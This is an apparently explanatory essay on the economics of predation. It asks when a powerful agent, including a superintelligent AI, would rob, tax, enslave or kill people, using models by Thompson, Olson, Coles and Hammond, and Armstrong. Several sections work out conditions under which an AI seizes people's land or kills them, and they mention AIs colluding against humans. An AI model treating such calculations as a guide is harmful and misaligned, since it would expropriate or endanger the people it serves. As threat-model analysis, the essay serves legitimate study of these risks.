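# When would it pay a powerful agent to take people's property or kill them, and does the answer change with many agents?

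## The question, and what "efficient" means when one side can kill the other

Economists who study predation ask when someone gains more by taking from other people than by trading with them. They have studied bandits, slaveholders, feudal lords and governments. Each of these is a strong agent, meaning a person, a state or an AI system that can overpower the people it deals with, at some loss to itself. What does such an agent gain by leaving people alive and in possession of their property? Does the answer for one agent facing one person still hold when there are many people and several strong agents?

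Much of the current dispute concerns artificial superintelligence, meaning an AI system whose abilities far exceed those of the best humans. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson 2026) describes the conventional view that such a system will take people's resources because resources would help it achieve its goals, whatever those are. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an economic reason to expect this. An AI might well prefer trading with people to ignoring them, but would much rather seize what they own than trade, because it could put the same resources to much better use. The essay allows exceptions only for an AI with suitable motives, or one that expects to lose more from the attempt than it would gain.

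Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, grants that the AI may give no weight to human welfare but still rejects the conclusion. He argues that the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot punish the AI or leave for a rival, and the AI cares little about the future. *The case for AI property rights* adds that AIs with their own property would have reason to fear expropriation becoming common, but that a single dominant AI would not.

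None of the optimists' arguments depends on the AI being kind. The two sides disagree mainly about how much the AI would lose by taking people's property, which depends on its circumstances and on who else is around.

### What a strong agent can do

Facing one person, a strong agent has roughly six options.

- **Ignore her.** The agent spends nothing and gets nothing.
- **Trade.** It pays a price that she accepts for her goods, her land or her work.
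- **Tax.** It takes part of what she produces, period after period, and leaves her enough to go on producing.
- **Enslave.** It takes control of her labour. It must then cover her upkeep, which is what she needs per period to stay alive, and the cost of guarding her.
- **Expropriate.** It takes her property without her consent or without full payment, in part or in whole. A tax she never agreed to is a mild case.
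- **Kill and replace.** It removes her and gives the resources she used to another worker, a machine or some other use.

An agent that takes everything a person owns may kill her without intending to. She then has to live on what she can earn, and if nobody will pay her enough to buy food, she starves.

The usual way to analyse the choice is to add up what the agent gains from each option, subtract what it loses, and pick the option with the largest net gain. If the analysis includes only one agent and one person, it leaves out how others respond. Other people who see what happens to her may work less, hide their goods, flee, arm themselves or join forces. Other strong agents may bid for her work or worry that they are next. The figures themselves also depend on conditions outside the pair. For example, the price of her labour depends on how many other people offer the same labour and on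 how much it would cost to use a machine instead.

The small case is still the place to start, because "efficient" already causes trouble there.

### Three standards applied to one killing

An action is privately profitable if it leaves the strong agent better off, whatever happens to anyone else. A change is a Pareto improvement if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off, and an outcome is Pareto efficient if no Pareto improvement is possible. A change is Kaldor-Hicks efficient if the winners gain enough that they could compensate the losers, whether or not they do.

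In an invented case, a woman owns a plot of land that produces 10 units a year for her. She needs 8 to live. A strong agent could make 50 from the same plot. Without the land, her work would be worth 3 to an employer. Nobody else is involved, and the agent does not care whether she lives.

If the agent respects her ownership, it can rent the plot from her. At a rent of 20, she has twice what she had before and the agent keeps 30. Any rent between 10 and 50 leaves both better off.

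Now suppose it kills her and takes the plot. The cost of killing her could be anything from trivial to ruinous, so the table uses two values, each spread over the years to give an annual figure.

| Standard | Killing costs 2 a year | Killing costs 12 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Is it more profitable than renting at 20? | Yes: 48 against 30 | Yes: 38 against 30 |
| Is it a Pareto improvement on leaving her alone? | No: she dies | No: she dies |
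| Is the result Pareto efficient? | Yes: with her alive, the agent could get 45 at most | No: she could give up the plot, live on 8 and leave the agent 45 |
| Is it Kaldor-Hicks efficient, judged by what she would accept in return for dying? | No: no payment is enough | No: no payment is enough |
| Is it Kaldor-Hicks efficient, judged by what she could pay to be spared? | Yes: she can offer 45, and the agent gets 48 by killing | No: she can offer 45, and the agent gets only 38 by killing |

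If she stays alive, the agent can have at most 45, which is the 50 from the land plus the 3 her work is worth, minus the 8 she needs to live.

In the table, killing at a cost of 12 beats renting but is wasteful, because she and the agent would both prefer a deal in which she hands over the land and the agent feeds her, though they might not be able to make or keep such a deal. Killing wastes resources in this example only if it costs more than 5, which is her upkeep minus the value of her work. Below that, the Pareto criterion gives no reason to object to the result, even though killing her was not a Pareto improvement.

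The other oddity is that the Kaldor-Hicks test gives opposite answers at a cost of 2, depending on how the loss is measured. The test is defined in terms of compensating the loser, and most people would say that no sum compensates someone for being killed. Cost-benefit analysts often ask instead what the loser would pay to prevent the change. The two amounts tend to be similar for a small nuisance but not for a death, because there is a limit to what she can pay but none to what she would demand.

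There is also no common unit for comparing the victim's loss with the taker's gain in a forced transfer. Econlib's *Jeff Hummel on the Wealth of Slaves and Slave Owners* makes this point about slavery in the American South, where most forced transfers went from poor slaves to rich slaveholders. On this argument, assuming that the slaveholders' gains equalled the slaves' losses would bias the comparison in slavery's favour.

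### The same land under a different title

In a variant of this case, the agent holds the title to the plot from the start and never touches the woman. Everything else is the same.

She needs 8 units a year and can earn 3. If she rented the plot and farmed it, she would have 2 left for rent after eating, and the agent would give up 50. If she worked for her keep, the agent would pay 8 for work worth 3. She can offer nothing that would make keeping her alive profitable for the agent, so she dies.

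The outcome is Pareto efficient. Saving her would take 5 units a year more than her work brings in. Only the agent has them, and giving them up would make it worse off.

The outcome in which she owned the land and lived on the rent was Pareto efficient as well. So the same woman, with the same needs and skills, on the same land and next to the same agent, lives in one efficient outcome and dies in another. Write *u* for her upkeep, *w* for what her work is worth and *r* for the rent she receives. She lives if

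*r* + *w* ≥ *u*.

With the title, *r* can be anything up to 50. Without it, *r* is zero, and everything hangs on whether *w* reaches 8.

The reason is that what she owns limits what she can pay for her life. She wants to live just as much in both cases, but in a market her wish counts only as far as she can back it with goods or labour, and she has either a plot worth up to 50 a year or 3 units' worth of labour. Economists say there is a wealth effect when what a person will pay for something depends on how rich they are. The effect is minor for bread or haircuts, but it determines the result when survival is for sale and a person's starting property decides whether they have anything to bid with.

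This conclusion depends on a few assumptions. If the agent, or anybody else with food to spare, would give up 5 units a year to keep her alive, then letting her die is inefficient. If her work were worth 9 instead of 3, she would survive under either title. And if she expected to earn more later, she might borrow against those earnings, provided a lender believed her.

The happy version also assumes that the agent respects the owner's title. If the agent is strong enough to kill her, her title protects her only as far as something makes the agent respect it, whether that is a court, an army, a rival, or the agent's own interest in being trusted. The dispute about superintelligence is largely about whether any of these would still exist.

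### Why the Coase theorem does not settle it

According to the Coase theorem, if property rights are clear and people can bargain without cost, they will reach an efficient outcome whoever holds the rights at first. A stronger version adds that resources will end up in the same use either way. For example, if a factory's smoke spoils a laundry's washing and a filter costs less than the damage, the filter will be installed whichever side the law favors, and the law will affect only who pays for it.

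The theorem holds for the land. The agent can make 50 from the plot and the woman can make 10, so the agent ends up farming it whoever owned it first. Bargaining over her life also leads to an efficient outcome under either title, but whether she lives depends on who holds the title at the start. The stronger version of the theorem, which says the outcome is the same under either title, fails here because it requires wealth effects to be negligible, and they are large enough to change the outcome.

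Force is a second obstacle. The theorem takes rights as given and describes what people do with them, but a strong agent chooses whether there will be any rights to bargain over. If it kills the other side, it also removes the only person with an interest in objecting.

White (2008), in *Can Economics Rank Slavery Against Free Labor In Terms of Efficiency?*, argues that neither the Pareto nor the Kaldor-Hicks standard ranks slavery and free labour. Markets can move resources to their most valued uses, or fail to, whether people start out owning their own labour or some start out owning the labour of others. White adds that these standards are least decisive where most is at stake, because wealth effects are largest there, and that ranking the two systems requires explicitly ethical criteria.

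Glick and Lozada, economists at the University of Utah, go further and argue that every definition of an efficiency improvement favours wealthy people and firms, either because it depends on the existing distribution of assets or because it rewards those with political influence or the money to go to court quickly. The land example shows only that an efficiency judgement takes the starting distribution as given. But when one side starts with everything, the practical result is much as Glick and Lozada describe.

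Coercion can still be judged by its efficiency. Even if one accepts the slaveholder's title as the starting point, a particular act of slaveholding may be wasteful.

### Competitive equilibrium with slaves

In the standard model, a competitive equilibrium, also called a Walrasian equilibrium after Léon Walras, is a situation where everyone takes prices as given and does as well as they can within their budget, and supply matches demand in every market. Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu, among others, worked out conditions under which such prices exist. By the first welfare theorem, any such equilibrium is Pareto efficient.

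Bergstrom (1971), in *On the Existence and Optimality of Competitive Equilibrium for a Slave Economy*, extended the Arrow-Debreu existence theory to an economy with slavery, which took some technical work that the earlier proofs had not needed. Market-clearing prices can therefore exist even when some people own others, with a slave's labour counted among the owner's possessions.

Bergstrom criticised a well-known calculation by Conrad and Meyer, who found that on the eve of the American Civil War the price of a slave roughly equalled the present value of the slave's labour services, meaning what the future services were worth at the time of purchase. They took this as evidence that ordinary economic forces would not have ended slavery. Bergstrom objected that the match showed only that slaves were priced accurately, since any income-yielding asset in a working market sells for about the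 present value of its income. Whether slavery could last depended on two other calculations.

One question is whether a newborn slave had a positive present value. An infant needs years of upkeep before doing any work, and if the later surplus did not cover that cost, owners would have had no reason to let slaves raise children. Bergstrom found that the surplus did cover it. The other question is whether a freed adult, with a free person's better incentives and wider opportunities, could earn more than enough to repay the purchase price. Bergstrom calls the evidence on this spotty, but it suggested that freed adults often could.

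The repayment question is a test of efficiency that takes the slaveholder's title as given. Suppose an enslaved man produces 12 units a year and needs 8 to live, so his owner clears 4. If he were free, he would produce 15. He could then pay his former owner 5 a year and keep 10, and both would be better off. In that case, keeping him enslaved is Pareto inefficient even if we accept every right the law gave the owner. But if he would produce only 11 as a free man, he would have just 3 left after meeting his needs, and could not match the 4 the owner already gets. His enslavement would then be Pareto efficient, however much he wanted to be free, because the owner already holds title to his labour and he has nothing else to offer.

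An owner may also have motives other than money. According to an article on slavery at Econlib, an economics website, Adam Smith thought slavery was usually unprofitable and lasted so long because people love to domineer. Other early economists doubted that it was unprofitable, yet almost all of those who discussed the question at length condemned it as inefficient. The two views are consistent, because a practice can enrich the people who run it and still reduce total wealth.

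### Competitive equilibrium in which some people die

The standard existence proofs assume that everyone could survive without trading, though most students of economics never notice this. Trade in these models is voluntary and so never leaves anyone worse off, which means everyone survives with trade too. Coles and Hammond (1993), in *Walrasian Equilibrium without Survival*, point out that hardly anyone in a real economy could live for long on their own resources. They dropped the assumption and asked how much of the theory still held. They had found only three earlier works that did without the assumption, including Bergstrom's, and all three looked for conditions under which everyone survives.

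The leading example is a population of farmers who differ only in how much land they own. Growing one unit of the crop takes fixed amounts of land and labour. A farmer who gets less than the subsistence amount of food dies, and his labour is lost. Land, labour and food trade in perfectly competitive markets.

As an illustration, with numbers chosen for this report, suppose each unit of the crop takes 1 unit of land and 1 of labour. Each person can supply 16 units of labour and needs 8 units of food. There are 12 units of land per person, and 40% of the farmers own no land.

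The land can yield 12 units of food per head, 50% more than everyone needs. But people offer 16 units of labour per head, and the land can use only 12. If everyone stayed alive, this surplus would drive the wage to zero and the landless would have no income. The labour market clears only when a quarter of the population has died, all of them landless. The wage then settles at half a unit of food per unit of labour, exactly enough to keep a full-time worker alive. The surviving landless, 15% of the original population, live on 8 units each, and the landowners average 18.

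There was enough food to feed the people who starved, yet the result is Pareto efficient. Land already limits the crop, so one more labourer would add nothing to it, and the 8 units he needs would have to come from somebody else.

The distribution of land affects who dies and how many. If only a tenth of the farmers are landless, and fewer than three quarters have enough land to feed themselves, a quarter still die. Some of these own small plots and rent them out, but the rent doesn't buy enough food to keep them alive. If four fifths own enough to feed themselves, the wage is zero and the other fifth die.

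Coles and Hammond then prove general versions. The main technical difficulty is that survival is all or nothing, whereas the usual proofs need smooth trade-offs. Their assumptions deal with this difficulty.

- The population is so large that each individual is negligible, so the *share* who survive can vary smoothly.
- What people need to stay alive varies from person to person, so that no sizeable group sits exactly on the edge of survival at any given prices.
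- Everyone prefers living on any terms to dying on any terms.
- Life itself has no price. People buy the food that keeps them alive, and nobody can buy or sell the right to live.

Under these and some more routine conditions, the classical results hold. An equilibrium exists and is Pareto efficient, although some people may die in it. Conversely, under some further conditions, any Pareto efficient allocation is a market equilibrium after suitable lump-sum transfers.

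They also show that those who die cannot "block" the outcome. In economic theory, a group blocks an outcome if its members could withdraw, use only what they own, and all do better. The landless cannot do this because they own only their labour, and they need land to grow food.

In the example, sharing out the land equally would save everyone. So would a tax on land rents that pays every person enough to live on. With the numbers above, a tax rate of two thirds pays everyone 8 units and lowers the landowners' average from 18 to a little under 15. Because the landowners lose, the reform is not a Pareto improvement, and by that standard nothing was wrong to begin with. Food subsidies, the obvious political remedy, do nothing in this model. Producers' prices rise by the amount of the subsidy, taxes take the money back, and consumers face the same prices as before. This result depends on the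 fixed recipe for growing the crop.

Coles and Hammond think their model's main limitation is that it leaves out time. Real famines unfold over months, malnutrition often kills through disease, and people leave their land to look for food. They believe a dynamic model would not change the lesson much, but they did not build one.

The model also leaves out force, and this omission matters more for the question of the strong agent. All property is secure and every trade is voluntary, so the result doesn't show when a strong agent would rob or kill. It does show that even if an agent never steals and always pays the market price, that doesn't protect people who own too little to live on and whose work is worth less than their upkeep.

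An outcome can be efficient in this sense and still be morally wrong. Coles and Hammond write of the "ethical inadequacy of the Pareto criterion" unless it is combined with judgements about distribution, or at least about relieving extreme poverty. They write that starvation can be Pareto efficient, in the same way that giving a dictator everything he wants is.

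## When taking pays better than trading: one strong agent and the people it can rob

In Coles and Hammond's model, people starve even though nobody steals from them. A strong agent that can steal also has to consider how people will behave afterwards. If they expect to lose whatever they make, they will make less, leaving less to take next year. The main economic argument that the strong will restrain themselves starts from this effect.

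### Roving and stationary bandits

In the 1920s, warlords controlled much of China. They taxed people heavily and kept much of the money. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, also suppressed bandits and defeated a sizeable roving army led by a man known as White Wolf. Most people in Feng's territory apparently preferred him to the bandits. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, the economist Olson (1993) asked why anyone would prefer a thief who stays to one who soon leaves.

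A roving bandit has no reason to leave anything behind, because the next band would take it. People who live among roving bandits therefore produce and save little, and the bandits find little to steal. A bandit who holds a territory and keeps other thieves out can collect every year, so he earns more by taking a regular share and leaving people enough to make work and saving worthwhile. He also gains by forbidding murder, since dead people produce nothing he can tax, and by spending money on public order and anything else that raises output enough to repay him. Olson calls this stake in other people's output an encompassing interest.

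Olson compares such a ruler to a rancher, who protects his cattle and gives them water, and rejects the view that he is a predator, like a wolf that preys on elk. But ranchers also slaughter cattle when the animals are worth more as meat, and Olson does not pursue that part of the comparison.

A strong agent gains by settling down only where people produce a surplus. Olson notes that hunter-gatherers had little reason to keep slaves or subjugate their neighbours, because a captive produced too little beyond his own subsistence to justify guarding him.

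### How much a secure ruler takes

McGuire and Olson (1996) formalized this in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*. In their model, a ruler with a monopoly on crime limits his "tax-theft" and pays for public goods purely out of self-interest.

A small example shows where he stops. Suppose the people of a territory would produce 100 units a year beyond what they need to live if nobody taxed them, and each percentage point of tax reduces that by 1 unit.

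| Tax rate | Surplus output | Ruler gets | People keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 25% | 75 | 18.75 | 56.25 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 75% | 25 | 18.75 | 6.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ruler chooses a rate of 50%, because above that output falls so fast that he collects less. His subjects do much better than if he took everything, but they keep only a quarter of what they would have had without him, and half the possible surplus is never produced. Both sides would prefer a fixed tribute of 30. People would then produce 100 and keep 70, and the ruler would get 30 instead of 25. This works only if they believe he won't take the rest later.

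How much the ruler spends on his subjects also depends on the tax rate. At a rate of one half, he recovers half of whatever a new road adds to output, so he builds it only if it adds at least twice its cost. In Olson's example the rate is one third, so the last dollar of public spending has to raise national income by three dollars.

McGuire and Olson compare this ruler with a majority that governs in its own interest. Its members also earn income in the market, so a heavy tax costs them some of that income as well as tax revenue, and they take less than an autocrat would. If they earn a large enough share of market income, they redistribute nothing to themselves. A strong agent with no income from the human economy except what it takes would behave like the autocrat.

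The ruler limits the tax only because people produce much less as it rises. If each percentage point of tax reduced output by only half a unit, his revenue would keep rising until the rate reached 100%, where he would collect the whole remaining surplus of 50. He would then have no reason to leave anyone more than subsistence.

A ruler must also expect to stay in power long enough for taxing to bring in more than seizing. Suppose a mill is worth 40 and brings in 4 a year in tax. A ruler who expects to lose power in five years collects 20 by taxing the mill and 40 by seizing it. Olson's general rule is that a ruler gains by confiscating any asset that will yield less tax during his tenure than the asset is worth. A ruler who expects to lose power soon also gains from repudiating his debts and printing money. At the extreme, a ruler with no interest in future output turns back into a roving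 bandit. Subjects therefore have a good reason to want their king to live long.

Even a ruler who plans to stay for decades has trouble convincing people that their property is safe. He can promise never to confiscate it, but an absolute ruler can by definition overrule any judge who tries to hold him to that promise. Olson found no example in history of a long, unbroken line of absolute rulers who always respected their subjects' property.

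### An AI that people can punish or escape

Thompson applies this reasoning to superintelligent AI. In the November 2025 version of his paper, the AI wants zinc to make paperclips, and people own the zinc. He starts with circumstances that favour people and then weakens their position step by step.

At first, people have a government strong enough to punish the AI. The AI either buys the zinc or steals it, and people then decide whether to punish the AI. Punishment can mean a fine, a limit on electricity or computing power, or the loss of a bond that the AI posted for good behaviour. The AI would most like to steal without being punished, but would rather buy than steal and be punished.

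The AI's choice then depends on whether people would really carry out the punishment. If they lose 10 from a theft and would lose 4 by punishing it, they will punish it, and the AI, expecting this, buys instead of stealing. If they lose only 3 from the theft, they do better to let it go, so the AI steals. Thompson accepts this result and points out that societies tolerate some crime because perfect enforcement would cost too much. But he considers a single encounter. In a longer relationship, an AI could take a great deal in small amounts unless people were willing to punish minor thefts at a loss to discourage later ones.

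Next, the AI becomes too strong to punish, but equally strong AIs rule neighbouring areas. People can move part of their zinc production to a rival. The local AI can steal everything, or it can "skim", which means taking little enough that people stay. If it ever steals everything, they leave for good, so an AI that cares enough about future income skims.

Fleeing to a rival AI helps only if the rival takes less. Thompson suggests that the rival might have less use for zinc, be more benevolent or be better at stealing. He doesn't address whether rival AIs would form a coalition, except to say that people can't escape if the AIs collude. People who flee can take their skills and some equipment, but a farmer has to leave his land behind.

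### One AI with no rival

In the third version, people have nowhere to go and cannot punish anyone. The AI can tax them, leaving enough that they keep producing, or it can steal everything. Stealing everything brings in more than taxing in the first year but less in every later year, because people no longer have a reason to produce much.

Let *S* be the first haul from stealing, *s* each later haul and *T* the yearly tax. Let *d* be the AI's discount factor, the weight between 0 and 1 that it puts on next year's gains relative to this year's. Taxing forever is worth

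*T* + *dT* + *d*²*T* + … = *T* / (1 − *d*).

Stealing is worth

*S* + *ds* + *d*²*s* + … = *S* + *ds* / (1 − *d*).

The AI prefers to tax if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − *d*) gives *T* ≥ *S* − *dS* + *ds*, and rearranging that gives Thompson's condition:

*d*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

The same inequality also describes an AI that skims to stop people from fleeing to a rival.

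If *S* = 100, *T* = 30 and *s* = 5, the condition becomes 95*d* ≥ 70, so the AI taxes if *d* is at least about 0.74. Stealing gets it 70 more than taxing today, but 25 less in every later year. With *d* = 0.8, taxing is worth 150 and stealing 120. With *d* = 0.6, taxing is worth 75 and stealing 107.5.

A threshold of 0.74 is easy to meet. An investor with that discount factor would demand a return of about 36% a year. But the threshold depends heavily on the other numbers.

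| First haul *S* | Tax *T* | Later haul *s* | AI taxes if *d* is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 5 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 30 | 20 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 10 | 5 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 5 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 30 | 30 | No value below 1 is enough |

People who have accumulated a lot and produce little each year are in the most danger, because the first robbery yields a lot compared with what a tax would bring in.

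Thompson expects a superintelligent AI to be very patient because, with backup copies, it has no natural lifespan and most of its existence lies in the future. But the tax may not last as long as the AI does. Suppose the AI has a discount factor of 0.99 and sees a 30% chance each year that it will stop needing what people make, perhaps because machines can make it more cheaply. A payment due next year is then worth 0.99 × 0.7, or about 0.69, of a payment today. That is below 0.74, so the AI steals even though it is very patient.

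Some researchers have proposed building AIs that care only about the near future, since such AIs might have less reason to seek power or resist shutdown. Thompson uses his condition to argue that if a short-sighted AI does have power, it will take resources in especially harmful ways. Both claims could be true, because the proposal is meant to keep AIs from becoming powerful and his warning is about AIs that already are.

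He also suggests that the AI might limit its own powers, by fixing a tax schedule or capping its share, to encourage people to produce more. This is the fixed tribute from the earlier example, and Olson's objection about promises applies to it. If nobody can hold the AI to the limit, people will trust it only while they think the AI gains from keeping it.

### Payment in advance

In the last version, the AI gets only one opportunity to take from people, as might happen if many AIs each had only weak control over them. The AI would immediately take any zinc they stockpiled, so people make only enough for themselves. The AI can steal that small amount, ignore people and get its zinc elsewhere, or pay now for zinc they will make later.

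Even here, the AI needs a little patience, because it pays before it receives the zinc. Thompson finds that the AI will pay in advance if the weight it puts on the later delivery is at least *I*/*E*, where *I* is what it gets by ignoring people and *E* is what the purchase is worth. With *I* = 24 and *E* = 30, the weight must be at least 0.8. A less patient AI ignores people, who then live at subsistence.

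*Trading with Bandits* (Leeson 2007) studies commerce in west central Africa in the late nineteenth century. Caravans, typically of 70 or 80 people, travelled inland to get ivory, beeswax and wild rubber for European exporters on the coast. They had more guns than the villages they visited, largely because they were the villagers' only source of guns. A village could refuse to deal with a caravan that had robbed it before, but this gave little protection, because the villagers couldn't move away and the caravan could rob them again.

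Many villages kept almost nothing in stock and took payment in advance. The villagers then went to hunt elephants or collect rubber, sometimes taking months or years to deliver. They asked for payment in cloth, alcohol and tobacco, which they used up quickly, so the caravan could not take the payment back on its next visit. A trader who had paid in advance also had a reason to protect the villagers from other caravans, because they could not deliver the goods if they were killed.

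Leeson's evidence comes from the reports of about 20 European travellers. He finds few mentions of credit in the first half of the nineteenth century and many in the second half, after Portugal banned the slave trade in Angola in 1836 and abolished slavery there in 1858. This fits his explanation, because credit let villagers leave rubber in the forest, where caravans couldn't easily steal it, but gave them little protection against caravans that came for slaves. The pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of his travellers wrote in the second half of the century, and because a buyer might well have to finance a long elephant hunt even if robbery were impossible.

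Villages that held much of their wealth in slaves and livestock also defended themselves by demanding tribute before they would trade. Patient caravans paid because they valued trade more than plunder, while impatient ones robbed the village anyway. Leeson describes the tribute as a risk premium that peaceful traders paid to help cover the losses caused by violent ones.

Neither his model nor Thompson's includes the months of work that villagers would save by taking the advance and then doing nothing, so in both models people always deliver. With that saving included, villagers deliver only if they would lose more by defaulting, but the small stocks that protect them from robbery also leave little to seize. In one of Leeson's cases, a trader whose debtor could not pay took ten men and ten goats instead.

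Refusing to produce is a defence only if the strong agent can't easily force people to work. An agent that can guard and punish workers may prefer to enslave them. Thompson expects a patient AI to feed, treat and educate its slaves to the extent that this increases what it can extract from them, and to avoid torture that reduces it. Productive slaves would therefore suffer less cruelty, but his argument doesn't protect people who produce less than it takes to feed them.

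### Taking the harvest and taking the land

In the models above, people are protected because they still have to produce next year's output. But much of what people own already exists, and land, minerals and company shares stay useful even if the owner is angry, absent or dead.

The woman in the earlier example produces 10 units a year on her plot and needs 8 to live, while a strong agent could make 50 from it. The agent can tax her at most 2 units a year, but if it takes the plot, it gets 50 this year and every year after. In Thompson's notation, *S* and *s* are both 50 and *T* is 2, so his condition becomes 0 ≥ 48, which no discount factor can satisfy.

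More generally, if later hauls are at least as large as the tax, stealing brings in more at the start and no less afterwards. Thompson rules this case out by assuming that *T* is larger than *s*. That assumption is reasonable for goods that people have to make again, but usually false for land that the agent can use better than its owner.

Patience even makes seizing land more attractive. If the agent could rent the plot for 20 a year, taking it would save 20 every year. Those savings are worth 200 at a discount factor of 0.9 and 2,000 at 0.99, so a more patient agent would accept a much larger one-time fight for the land.

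Types of property differ in how much help the taker needs.

- **Minerals** in the ground need a miner but not an owner. If the agent has its own machines, it loses nothing by removing the owner.
- **Shares** are worth something because of a company's workers, customers and equipment, and the shareholder rarely contributes to the daily business. The taker does need somebody to honour the transfer, such as a court or the company's managers, or else direct control of what the company owns.
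- **Buildings and machines** fall in between. The agent can take those that exist, but people who expect to lose the next factory will not build it. This matters to the agent only if it still wants people to build factories.

The AI might do better to trade for zinc or to take it, depending on who is better at producing it. If people mine and refine zinc better than the AI could at the same cost, taking their stock now means less zinc later. If the AI has better mining equipment, it would rather have the mine. Thompson expects people to keep producing because the AI has more valuable things to do with its time. Even if that is a reason for the AI to leave the digging to people, it doesn't give the AI a reason to let them own the mine.

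Seizing assets could still leave the agent worse off if it frightened other people whose work the agent needs, but there are no such people when there is only one agent and one group of victims.

### Adding the option to kill

The AI in Thompson's model can trade with people, tax them, skim from them, steal from them or ignore them, but it cannot kill them and use what they leave behind. People survive every theft and go on producing at least a little.

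Suppose killing everyone costs 100 once. The AI takes the same first haul of 100, and from the next year on it gets 40 a year from the land and materials that people used to occupy. Taxing and stealing bring in the same amounts as before. The totals are:

| Discount factor | Tax | Steal | Kill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 | 105 | 40 |
| 0.95 | 600 | 195 | 760 |

The impatient AI robs people and leaves them alive, while the patient one kills them because it gives the permanent gain more weight relative to the initial cost. If the land and materials brought in only 20 a year, the patient AI would get 380 from killing and would tax instead. A more patient AI therefore leans toward whichever use of the resources yields more each year, which is taxation only if living people bring in more than the resources would without them.

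An AI that wants nothing people make is the extreme case. Thompson argues that it would have little reason to steal, though it might harm people as a side effect, for example through pollution. People could then pay it to stop, and the worse the harm, the more they would want to. But like the woman without land, they can pay only with what they have, and it must be something the AI values and cannot take. And an AI with no use for human labour may still want land and energy.

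### Are Thompson's three conditions enough?

According to Thompson, sanctions, exit or patience can each prevent the worst outcome, in which the AI takes everything, if it is strong enough.

His last version shows that the three failures together need not lead to disaster. If people have no stocks and stealing takes effort, even an impatient AI may neither rob nor kill them, though they would be poor.

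The more important claim, that any one safeguard is enough, holds only under his assumptions. A credible sanction deters theft if people can still carry it out afterwards. An AI that could disarm or kill them during the theft would have no punishment to fear.

Being able to leave does not by itself protect people from the first theft. The AI must meet the same patience condition to refrain from stealing in the versions with and without rivals. An impatient AI takes everything once, and people then flee without their property. They are better off than if they had stayed, but someone who has lost their savings or land may not survive the move.

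An AI that looks far ahead has less reason than a short-sighted one to take people's property or kill them if those people make something it wants, produce less when it takes more, and are worth more to it as taxpayers than their property would be without them. It has more reason to do so if machines can do the same work for less, or if it mainly wants the land.

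## When a person's upkeep costs more than their work is worth

A common reply to fears about machines is that people will always have something to sell, even to an agent that is better than they are at everything. This reply is based on the principle of comparative advantage, which the English economist David Ricardo set out in 1817. A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if they give up less of other goods to make it than a trading partner would.

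In *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong imagines a person who needs 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video. An AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video, so it is far more efficient at both. But the AI gives up four hamburgers for each video it makes, while the person gives up only one, so the person has a comparative advantage in videos.

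If the person trades the AI one video for two hamburgers, both save energy. The person spends 10,000 joules making the video instead of 20,000 making the hamburgers, and the AI spends 10 joules making the hamburgers instead of 20 making the video. Any exchange rate between one and four hamburgers per video would leave both better off.

### What the principle leaves open

Suppose a person has 20,000 joules to spend each day. On her own, she can make two hamburgers. If she instead makes two videos and trades them, she gets four. If she needs five to stay alive, she starves even though trade has doubled her income. The principle implies that she does better by trading than by working alone, but what she earns may still not cover her upkeep.

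The example also gives her the energy. If she had to buy it in the same market as the AI, she would be bidding against a buyer that could make 500 videos with the 10,000 joules she needs to make one.

Armstrong expects an AI that can seize people's energy to prefer that to trading with them, because seizing yields more. Each time the AI trades for a video, it saves 10 joules, but taking the energy the person would have used to make the video gains it 10,000 joules.

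He suggests that if the person could make 100 videos a day, and the universe lasted only for that day, the AI would try to seize her energy even with a one in 50,000 chance of success. Her energy would let it make 50,000 videos, so the attempt would gain it one video on average and would be worthwhile only if it reduced the AI's own output by less than one video. If failing meant losing the day's trade with her, the AI would need about a one in 1,000 chance, because buying 100 videos instead of making them saves it enough energy to make 50 more. If the AI had as much energy as she did and would lose all of it by failing, it would need slightly better than even odds.

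Armstrong adds that the longer the future lasts, the worse the odds an AI would accept. This is true if what the AI loses by failing stays the same, but an AI that people could destroy also has more to lose when its future is longer.

Strong countries rarely conquer weak ones just because they could use the land better. One reason, according to Armstrong, is that hardly any country is better at everything, especially by a large margin. Most of a country's value also lies in its people and infrastructure, which an invader would have to win over or rebuild. Wars also damage the invader, and its own population and elites may refuse to support them. But if a conqueror had machines to do the people's work, the people's value would no longer deter it.

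### The horse analogy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, points out that Ricardo's law of comparative advantage never guaranteed that horses would avoid the glue factory once cars arrived. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* agrees but argues that the law does not apply to horses at all, because horses never traded with anyone.

Ricardo's example starts with two countries that can each manage without trade. England needs 220 hours of work to make one unit of cloth and one of wine, and Portugal needs 170. Neither has to accept a deal that leaves it worse off than this, so trade cannot hurt them. A horse does not own itself, so it cannot refuse a deal that leaves it worse off.

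The essay also gives the example of a dictator of England who has conquered Portugal. He would still want each country to specialize in what it is relatively good at. But whether the Portuguese lived well, or lived at all, would depend on what he wanted.

Yudkowsky's other example is the European arrival in the Americas. Ricardo's model implies that Europeans could have grown richer by trading peacefully and leaving the inhabitants their land. But they could grow even richer by taking the land, and conquerors sometimes take the labour as well. Yudkowsky also argues that a superintelligence would not necessarily value people's use of sunlight more than its own. The essay replies that even if it did, the superintelligence could probably force people to work.

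Horses are therefore a poor test of comparative advantage, but a farmer's choice about horses is fairly similar to a strong agent's choice about people. A farmer kept a horse while its work was worth more than its feed and stabling, and replaced it with a tractor when it wasn't. Unlike horses, people own property and can organize, sue and fight back, but this helps them only if the agent respects their ownership or has something to fear from them.

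### How wages could fall below subsistence

Even without any theft, machines could push wages below what people need to live. In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Matthew Barnett considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as technology that can replace human workers in every task. He starts from a standard formula for an economy's output *Y*:

*Y* = *A* *L*^*a* *K*^*b* *W*^*c*, where *a* + *b* + *c* = 1.

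Here *L* is labour, *K* is capital such as factories and roads, *W* is land, and *A* is the level of technology. The exponents show how much each input matters. In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more worker. If AGI can do any job, building more of it has the same effect on wages as adding workers.

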